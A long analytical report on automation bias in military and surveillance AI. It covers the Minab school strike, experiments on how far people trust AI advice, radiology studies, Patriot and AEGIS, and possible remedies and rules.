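The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's satellite image analysis showing that the building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, but US targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense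 Intelligence Agency data, as Military Times reports.

An analyst flagged the change in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

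The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had already reported longstanding deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Staff cuts made errors harder to catch. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes one of these cuts. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon program, launched in 2022, that called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper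 analysis of risks before an attack. Analysts could have checked the old data directly against a current map of civilians around the base, although such a map might not have covered the school in time.

Some of the decline began earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

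The workload was also heavy. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had developed many of the targets over several years, so the strike rate doesn't show how long analysts had to check each one. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

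### A false target that rested on silence

Accepting the site as a naval target meant accepting a positive claim, that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, and a negative finding, that the target database had no record of its current use as a school. The error went uncorrected because officials either trusted the absence of a record or never asked whether it was good evidence that the building was not a school.

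The absence of a warning in the target database, like an unmarked image of thick cloud, revealed almost nothing about what was at the site. The 2019 note could not reach the database, and the staff who later reviewed the building did not update it, so the chance that the database would contain a warning was close to zero.

The age of the data makes this worse. Suppose that 0.5% of the military buildings on a target list switch to civilian use each year (an invented rate). If no newer information reaches the list, about 5 of every 1,000 buildings will have changed when the images are one year old, and about 34 when they are seven years old. All 1,000 entries will look the same on the screen. A building that has gained its own wall and entrance is much more likely to have changed than the average one.

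Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that a good deal of information about the school was public, and that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt the target. They did not show automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because they saw nothing that contradicted the database.

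But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, officials accepted the system's information about the building but did not comply with a true alert about the age of that information.

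When a target carries an alert about old data, the lack of any record of a school there may mean nothing, though the alert is not evidence that the building is a school. How easy the alert was to ignore would depend on how many other targets carried it, and the sources gave no figure. If most entries for Iran were years out of date, officials would have seen it constantly, and people tend to stop responding to alerts that seldom lead to anything. Ignoring it would be much harder to excuse if it appeared on only a few entries.

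Commanders could also have requested target vetting, an optional process that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting for this one.

### The dispute over AI's part

The Pentagon used Maven Smart System heavily during the opening strikes. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. This does not show that Maven selected the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had done so, in a letter quoted in UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*.

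The press accounts conflict even on what the software did. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These descriptions may refer to the same activity, since a "point of interest" that a planner approves becomes a target. The difference matters for blame because people confirmed a model's proposals in the first account but chose the targets themselves in the second.

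Semafor's sources blame people, and the old database strongly supports them. The error was years old before any language model was involved, and a planner with a printed list from the same database would have made it too. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Both accounts could be right, because software can carry a human error through planning so quickly that nobody checks a recent photograph. On the published evidence, the school was on the list because of bad data, and AI is at most part of the reason nobody removed it.

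Even that smaller claim could describe a policy rather than a bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the individual operator. The study also considers it probable that early reports of Israeli operators approving Lavender's targets within seconds were wrong, and it attributes the system's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

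The Pentagon's records could probably settle much of this. They should show whether Maven proposed or ranked the site, which images were attached to it, who opened them and for how long, and whether the alert about old data appeared. But the Pentagon has not released its review. The findings reached Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the review had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding publication.

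Reported changes to targeting since the strike point towards more automation. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative for AI agents, and describes it as a step in that direction. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had called for reform and accountability, and treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

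An automated comparison might well have caught the school in Minab, because the information was public. It would also produce a negative finding, "no conflict found", for every other site on the list. Many villages have clinics and schools that no online map shows. If planners read "no conflict found" as "no civilians", the check would make them more confident about the sites where the map was blank.

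### Aircraft identification in nine countries

These cases show that people act on false threats, but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of false reports that analysts reject. Experiments can measure such rates and test whether people are more likely to believe an AI than a person giving the same advice.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest such experiment on a military task. Their interest came partly from two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the US Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews normally left the system on its automated settings.

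The 9,000 participants, about 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

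People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. With AI advice, the probability of a change was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. They expect the least informed to be wary of AI and the best informed to use it about as much as they should.

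The description of the aid made less difference. When the AI was described as extensively tested, people switched their answers about two percentage points more often. People who already trusted AI responded to this information, while those with little trust mostly ignored it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

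However, switching answers was correct if the first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The curve therefore shows who changes their answer easily after AI advice, but not whether the change was a mistake.

The participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds. They averaged 2.65 correct answers, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they had no time limit and could see every feature. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source described as extensively tested. An imagery analyst with years of training should have much better grounds for disagreeing, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to what analysts do.

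### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment in May 2025 with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The main comparison covers rounds with AI advice in which every feature was at least partly visible, so people could check the advice themselves.

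| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds compared | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds in the comparison, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. To estimate how often people accept a false report when they receive one, the researchers fitted a statistical model to only the rounds with wrong advice. It predicts 8.3% for cadets, with a plausible range of 4.4% to 12.1%, and 18.2% for the public, with a range of 15.0% to 21.3%. These rates are about twice the first two figures, as expected if roughly half of the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets accepted wrong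 advice less than half as often as the public.

The figure for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem, because it probably includes people whose first answer was already correct and who simply kept it. If about half of the advice was correct, then 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice, and it is hard to believe that people rejected that much good advice. The study also seems to have counted rounds whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer, because it reports almost exactly the total number of rounds with AI advice that its design would give, about 1,560 for the public and 520 for the cadets. Its conclusion that people rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice is therefore doubtful.

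The lower rate among cadets is a firmer finding, but military training may not be the cause. Cadets were much better at the task and knew more about AI. The model adjusts for both and still finds a difference, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and many more people had used a chatbot by the second. Cadets sensibly gave more weight to a well-tested source, switching after 8.5% of its recommendations, compared with 4.6% for a source still in testing. It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. Members of the public in this age group hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

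The experiment's most important limitation for surveillance, which the researchers acknowledge, is that its design could not test omission errors. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation, and in rounds without advice they gave a single answer. The experiment thus shows that future officers can often resist a wrong statement from an AI, but it provides no evidence on whether they would notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to mention.

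It doesn't isolate false threats either. Wrong advice could label a friendly aircraft as an enemy or an enemy as friendly, and the published rates combine the two errors. People might well accept one more readily than the other, since shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy pass are very different mistakes.

Disregarding a tool's correct output can also create a false threat. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, an error that training people to doubt their tools would not have prevented.

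### Aneurysms that were not there

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied only false positives. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel in the brain that can burst and kill. Nine radiologists in Munich examined 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks of a commercial AI product and once without. On ten scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The radiologists first saw five examples in which the AI was right, to build their trust, and were told to look at its marks before the original images.

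The table shows how often they rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm.

| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (three) | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced (three) | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced (three) | 63% | 63% |

Inexperienced readers recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with AI and for 9 without it. Most of the ratings that rose with AI were for places that the same reader had confidently called normal without it. The AI's marks therefore created doubt where there had been none, mostly among readers with less than a year's experience in the field.

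The AI also raised these readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but the study had so few readers and scans that the fall could be due to chance. If finding an aneurysm is worth an extra MRI scan, the inexperienced readers may have been right to defer to the AI. A surveillance agency could not assume that finding a real threat is worth sending an extra boarding party.

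Experience protected readers much more here than it did against unmarked cancers in the Nottingham study. The most likely reason is that a false mark, as in Sandia's letter task, shows the reader what to check, and an expert can recognise a normal loop. But three very experienced readers are too few to prove that experts are immune, and the readers' patients were not at risk.

The radiologists' comments suggest another reason why people act on alerts. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding because of the possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A radiologist who follows the AI for these reasons has examined the evidence and reached the right conclusion, but still acts on the alert.

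Security staff face a similar incentive. A principal who wrongly ignores a gun alert will have to explain a decision that is on record, whereas an analyst who misses a launcher in an unmarked image leaves no such record. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Dismissing an explicit alert probably feels more like an action than leaving an image closed. If so, fear of blame would push people to accept what a tool reports but do little to make them look for what it missed.

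The same study contains a hint of this. Almost all the radiologists agreed that a miss was worse than a false alarm, yet many worried little about aneurysms the software might miss because they assumed its developers had designed it to catch nearly everything. The experiment did not test that assumption.

### How each kind of error comes to light

A false threat usually gives people a claim they can investigate. Officials could compare the report about the Chinese ship with the intelligence behind it, and the district's reviewers could look at the picture of the student. If the officials had missed the error, the boarding party would have opened the cargo hold, and the police did search the student. When a threat is missed, people have no claim to investigate until an adversary acts or another source reports it.

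The second-look rule shows how much the two situations differ. Suppose an alarming report has a 10% chance of being false and a check would expose the error 80% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from acting on a false report would be more than 12.5 times the burden of the check, including any harm from the delay. Almost any military operation passes that test. If an unmarked image has a 1 in 942 chance of containing a target, and an analyst would find it 70% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the harm from a miss would be more than about 1,350 times the burden of the check.

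The difference also appears in the first example of an analyst's shift, with 30 marked images and 470 unmarked ones. An analyst who spent a minute on each image would find 14 false alarms among the marked images, about one every two minutes. Among the unmarked images, the analyst would find about three of the four misses, one every two hours and 48 minutes. The analyst would then remember the tool's false alarms vividly but have very little experience of its misses.

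The public record of incidents is skewed toward false threats for the same reason. The ship and the bag of crisps became news because people discovered, within hours or minutes, that the threat was not real. If a tool failed to mark a ship that was carrying weapons components, there would be no report to investigate and probably no story. A list of known incidents therefore doesn't show that false threats are the more common error.

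Some false threats also go undetected. The strike on Minab became known because it killed children in a recognisable school. If the building had been an empty warehouse that the Revolutionary Guards had abandoned years before, the strike would probably have counted as a success. Without inspections on the ground, it would be hard to tell how many of the 13,000 targets that US forces hit with Maven's help still matched their database entries.

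## Ways to reduce over-trust, and what they cost

A miss leaves no claim to investigate, so a remedy that works against false threats may do nothing about misses. Remedies can also make people too suspicious. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially where a strike could cause high collateral damage. Teaching such personnel to doubt the tool more would lead them to reject more of its good advice.

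### A first judgment without the tool

An analyst who studies an image before seeing the tool's output cannot stop searching early because the tool marked nothing. This should reduce both missed targets and false alarms, since the analyst will also have judged a row of fuel trucks before the tool labels them as launchers. The Swedish screening trial used a partial version of this method, in which radiologists could switch on the marks only after a first reading.

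An analyst who judged all 500 images first would need eight hours and 20 minutes, and the tool would save no work. The procedure makes more sense for the few images that the second-look rule prioritizes, such as those of a road where an intercept indicates a convoy.

There is little direct evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-trust. In experiments that count how often people switch to an AI's answer, such as *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), everyone answers first, so the results cannot show whether doing so helps. The West Point cadets also answered first, which may partly explain why they seldom followed wrong advice.

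People can also cling to a first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 trials where the AI's answer differed from the participant's first answer, people who had been more confident at first were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right. Such confidence leads people to reject good advice as well as bad. This matters because the experiments with coloured dots showed that people already underuse a good aid when they have the images in front of them.

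A first judgment also gives no protection if the analyst drops a correct sighting after seeing that the tool marked nothing. An agency could keep the first judgment on file and send every withdrawn sighting to a colleague, though this would take up the colleague's time.

### Random review of unmarked images

A manager could have analysts open a random sample of the images that the tool passed over. In the earlier example, 10 of the 9,415 unmarked images show activity. A random sample of 500 will contain, on average,

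500 × 10 ÷ 9,415 ≈ 0.53

of them. Opening the sample takes more than eight hours, and 58% of such samples contain no activity at all. If analysts recognise 70% of the targets they look at, they will find nothing in 68% of samples. If they also report a target in 1% of empty images, each sample will produce about five false reports.

Random review therefore takes about 22 hours to find each missed target. It is not much better as an audit of the tool. The table compares a tool that still has its tested sensitivity of 90% with one whose sensitivity has fallen to 50% because of camouflage.

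| Real sensitivity | Missed targets among unmarked images | Average number in a sample of 500 | Analysts find none | Analysts find one | Analysts find two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 9,415 | 0.53 | 68% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 50 of 9,455 | 2.6 | 15% | 29% | 56% |

If the manager investigates the tool only after two finds, the damaged tool will pass 44% of the time. If one find is enough, the sound tool will fail 32% of the time. Pooling ten samples would distinguish the tools well, with about four finds expected from the sound tool and 18 or 19 from the damaged one, but it would take 83 hours, and the adversary might change its habits in the meantime.

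Unlike the other remedies here, random review does not depend on anyone's guess about what the tool misses, so it can find a kind of target that nobody thought to test for. It does not reduce commission errors, however.

### Planted targets

Random samples make poor audits because nearly all the images in them contain no target. Twenty planted images that each contain a target show more clearly than 500 random ones whether a tool misses targets. Suppose an agency runs the tool on 20 images of known launchers and passes it if it marks at least 15. A tool with 90% sensitivity will fail about 1% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity will pass about 2% of the time.

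Testing with planted targets only measures how well the tool finds targets like them. If the planted launchers stand in the open while the adversary keeps its own under netting, the tool can pass the test and still miss the real ones. An agency therefore needs planted targets for frequent checks and random review to catch misses that the test designers didn't anticipate.

Planted targets can also test the analyst. The agency would hide the tool's mark on some of the planted images, mix them with images the tool left unmarked, and count how many of the planted targets the analyst finds. This count measures omission errors directly. To measure the omission effect, the agency would compare the result with that of other analysts who review the same images without the tool.

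Airports have for years used a similar system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and tells the screener straight away whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to take remedial training and pass a test before they go back to work.

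Screeners at the European airport in that study found 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed a scenario no attacker would choose. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. If screeners recognise some planted threats as fakes, the 88% overstates how well they would detect real ones. A launcher pasted into a satellite image with its shadow on the wrong side would inflate analysts' detection rate in the same way.

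Planting targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one part of the session, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into the 250 ordinary ones and circled the T after each answer. Students found more of the ordinary Ts in that part, and false alarms stayed rare. In later experiments with two possible targets, planting raised detection from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%.

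The benefit was narrow. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding the other target, an O. Eye tracking showed that this was because students looked sooner at shapes resembling the target researchers planted most often, without inspecting more of each display. An agency that planted only missile launchers might therefore do little to help an analyst notice a new antenna.

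Becker and colleagues also list methods that failed to help people find rare targets in other laboratories, including forcing a delay before answering and displaying the areas a person had not yet looked at. Planting targets worked better, but the experiments used one planted display for every three to five ordinary ones. Even at one for every five, 470 unmarked images would require 94 extra images, or about an hour and a half of additional review. Planting fewer may work, but these experiments did not test that. The agency would also have to reveal each planted target immediately and keep it out of the reporting system to avoid creating a false threat.

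### A lower alert threshold

Developers can set a tool to mark images on weaker evidence, which turns some of its misses into hits. Under the two-curve model behind d', a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would reach about 97% sensitivity if its developers let specificity fall to 85%. For 10,000 images, 100 of them with activity, the results are as follows.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
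|---|---|---|
| Targets marked | 90 | 97 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 3 |
| Empty images marked | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of marks that are true | 15% | 6% |

An analyst would need almost 17 hours to open the 997 additional marked images, which contain seven more targets. That is about two hours and 20 minutes per target, roughly a ninth of the time random review takes to find one, because images that score just below the threshold are much more likely than average to show a target.

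Analysts could easily lose this gain by ignoring alarms. Airport screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets when only 30% of alarms were true, and here only 6% would be true. If the extra false alarms led analysts to dismiss just eight of the 97 marked targets, the analysts would report fewer targets than they could have found before. But frequent false alarms can also make people rely less on a tool when it raises no alarm, as happened in the gauge experiment, so analysts might check more of the unmarked images.

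Lowering the threshold can reduce omission errors, but it adds opportunities for commission errors. It cannot help with a target that scores far below the threshold, such as a vehicle type missing from the training examples or a launcher under cloud.

### Outputs that state what the tool could see

"No activity detected" would mislead fewer people if the output also described the limits of the search. It might state that the satellite passed at 10:40, that cloud hid the northern third of the valley, and that the tool searches for wheeled launchers but not tracked ones. A summary could list which of the 40 field reports the language model received and which it used. If the model had left nine unused, an analyst could read them in 18 minutes.

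In the earlier example with 3,000 cloudy images, such a statement would let the analyst separate about 6,590 clear unmarked images, where the chance of activity is 1 in 942, from the cloudy ones, where it is still 1 in 100. Opening the cloudy images would be useless because the cloud hides the ground, but the analyst would know where to request another view, for instance from a radar satellite.

Nobody appears to have tested statements of this kind on people who monitor a silent tool. In the nearest experiments, people saw how confident an AI was in its answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that a confidence display led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which confidence scores also brought people's trust closer to the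 AI's accuracy. A surveillance tool could display its highest score for each unmarked image, much as the Swedish software did for scans, so that analysts could open the doubtful images first.

Explanations have a weaker record. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) acknowledges that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier studies, and argues that they help only when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. By that reasoning, an explanation of why an image contains no launcher is unlikely to help, because checking it means searching the whole image. A note about cloud is more likely to help because it takes only a second to check.

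These statements have their own risks. A detailed list of what the tool searched could reassure analysts too much, as highlighted key terms seem to have done in Sandia's tests with classified documents. If every output carries a warning, people may stop reading the warnings, as officials reportedly did with the alerts about old data before the strike on Minab.

### Results on file, deleted or boxed

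Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether two changes to how an AI's results are presented would make people less likely to accept its errors. Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter read out results that supposedly came from an AI, and the screen displayed "Normal" or "Abnormal". The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong, with eight false positives and four false negatives.

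In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another, that the results would be deleted. In the last, they again believed that the results would stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI reported an abnormality. The researchers left out one radiologist who had not believed the cover story. The table gives the other five's error rates on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

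| | No AI | Kept on file | Deleted | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed after a false "Normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for a scan after a false "Abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

A false "Normal" produced an omission effect of 30 percentage points when results stayed on file. The box reduced it to 18 points, although no box appeared on these images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the marked images, leaving more for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. Each session also included only 20 readings of the four missed cancers, so the drop from 33% to 21% amounts to two or three answers.

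Deleting the AI's results clearly reduced the acceptance of false positives, by about five points, but the difference for missed cancers could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI feels legally safer when disagreement would be on record. The radiologists knew that their readings affected no patients, so the pressure to agree could be stronger in practice.

If an intelligence agency deleted these records to get that benefit, investigators would lose the evidence they need to establish what a tool displayed before a strike and who looked at it. The agency could instead keep the records and promise analysts that nobody will hold a reasonable disagreement with the tool against them, but analysts might not believe the promise.

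### Training

Training is appealing largely because it costs little per shift. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the comparison of West Point cadets with the public suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel. But the experiment did not assign anyone to training, so it cannot show that training caused the difference. It also did not test omission errors.

Omission errors seem harder to reduce. Warnings made little difference in the mammography experiments, and extra instructions had a modest effect at best in Sandia's letter task. Warning analysts about a tool's misses also doesn't give them time to open more images.

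Training analysts in how to search may help more. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, an experiment with 60 participants, reports better detection after training that did not focus on particular targets. Such training could help analysts spot an adversary's vehicle of a kind nobody has seen before, but the experiment tested baggage screening and did not examine how people respond when a tool flags nothing.

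### Patriot and AEGIS

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army uses its Patriot missile defence system with how the Navy uses AEGIS, and shows what happens when whole organisations train people to trust a tool or to question it. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without a human order unless someone intervenes.

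Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics described the crews' training as rote drills that required little judgment. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. The two fatal accidents mentioned earlier, in which Patriot units fired on allied aircraft, were among three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target, so the crew had the final decision and made a commission error. A 2005 review blamed human and technical failures, including the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system.

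The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it automatically. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also told crews what to do when an aircraft did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly military aircraft. Because the equipment might be faulty, the crew should send aircraft to look. If there was no time for that, they should assume that the contact was an enemy.

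A surveillance team could write this kind of rule for unmarked images, with one instruction for when someone can check and another for when nobody can. The Navy's default shows how much depends on the second instruction, because friendly or civilian aircraft can also fail to answer.

The worst accident happened despite human control, when the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and shown that it was climbing, but the crew took it for a military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had pointed to a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical can still misread a correct output under extreme stress.

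The comparison rests on a handful of disasters, without a count of the engagements that went right under each approach. The services also face different threats, and the Navy's extra sailors take time that a Patriot crew may not have when a ballistic missile is incoming. Still, the cases make it hard to recommend scepticism as a general remedy. They are less useful for understanding missed targets, because in every case people fired at something the system had already detected.

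Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users, keep interfaces consistent when they upgrade a system, and revise their policies as its abilities change. For example, if an analyst qualified on a tool with 90% sensitivity, the organisation should tell them when an update or a new theatre of war changes that figure.

### What the rules require

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main international text that mentions automation bias. The United States drafted it, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It also asks for rigorous testing of the systems throughout their working lives. The Declaration is not legally binding.

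In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the Declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) describe automation bias as agreeing thoughtlessly with a system's recommendations. Steene had helped to develop the Declaration. An unmarked image is not a recommendation, so a state could follow their reading in full and never train anyone to question images the system leaves unmarked. The Declaration's testing requirement covers the AI but not the people who use it.

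US intelligence analysts work under the directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015, since amended). Several of its requirements apply to negative findings from AI tools, although it does not mention AI. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including completeness, age and possible deception. They must also explain their uncertainties, identify gaps in what they know, and consider alternative explanations. An analyst who wrote "the tool detected nothing" without adding that cloud covered a third of the area would fall short of these standards.

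Agencies enforce the standards through annual training and regular reviews of finished reports. These reviews can catch a badly worded negative finding, but they are unlikely to reveal a launcher in an image nobody opened, because the report will contain no trace of it. Neither the directive nor the Declaration requires anyone to test whether analysts catch what a tool misses.

Newer American rules deal with AI more directly. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a White House framework of October 2024 set minimum standards for risk assessment and called for monitoring of high-impact AI and for training guidelines. Mondaq reports that a further memorandum, in June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. The strategy was therefore due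 by late October.

Of the rules described here, only the airport regulation makes a person's right to keep working depend on the share of planted threats they find. It counts all misses, without separating out the additional ones that an automated aid causes. A comparable rule for surveillance would set a minimum hit rate for planted targets whose marks the agency had hidden, and someone would have to prepare new ones whenever the adversary's equipment changed.

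The Pentagon may struggle to staff that work. It had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's watchdog. GAO found that the office that oversees responsible AI faced workforce problems, while a strategy issued in January put speed first. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines.
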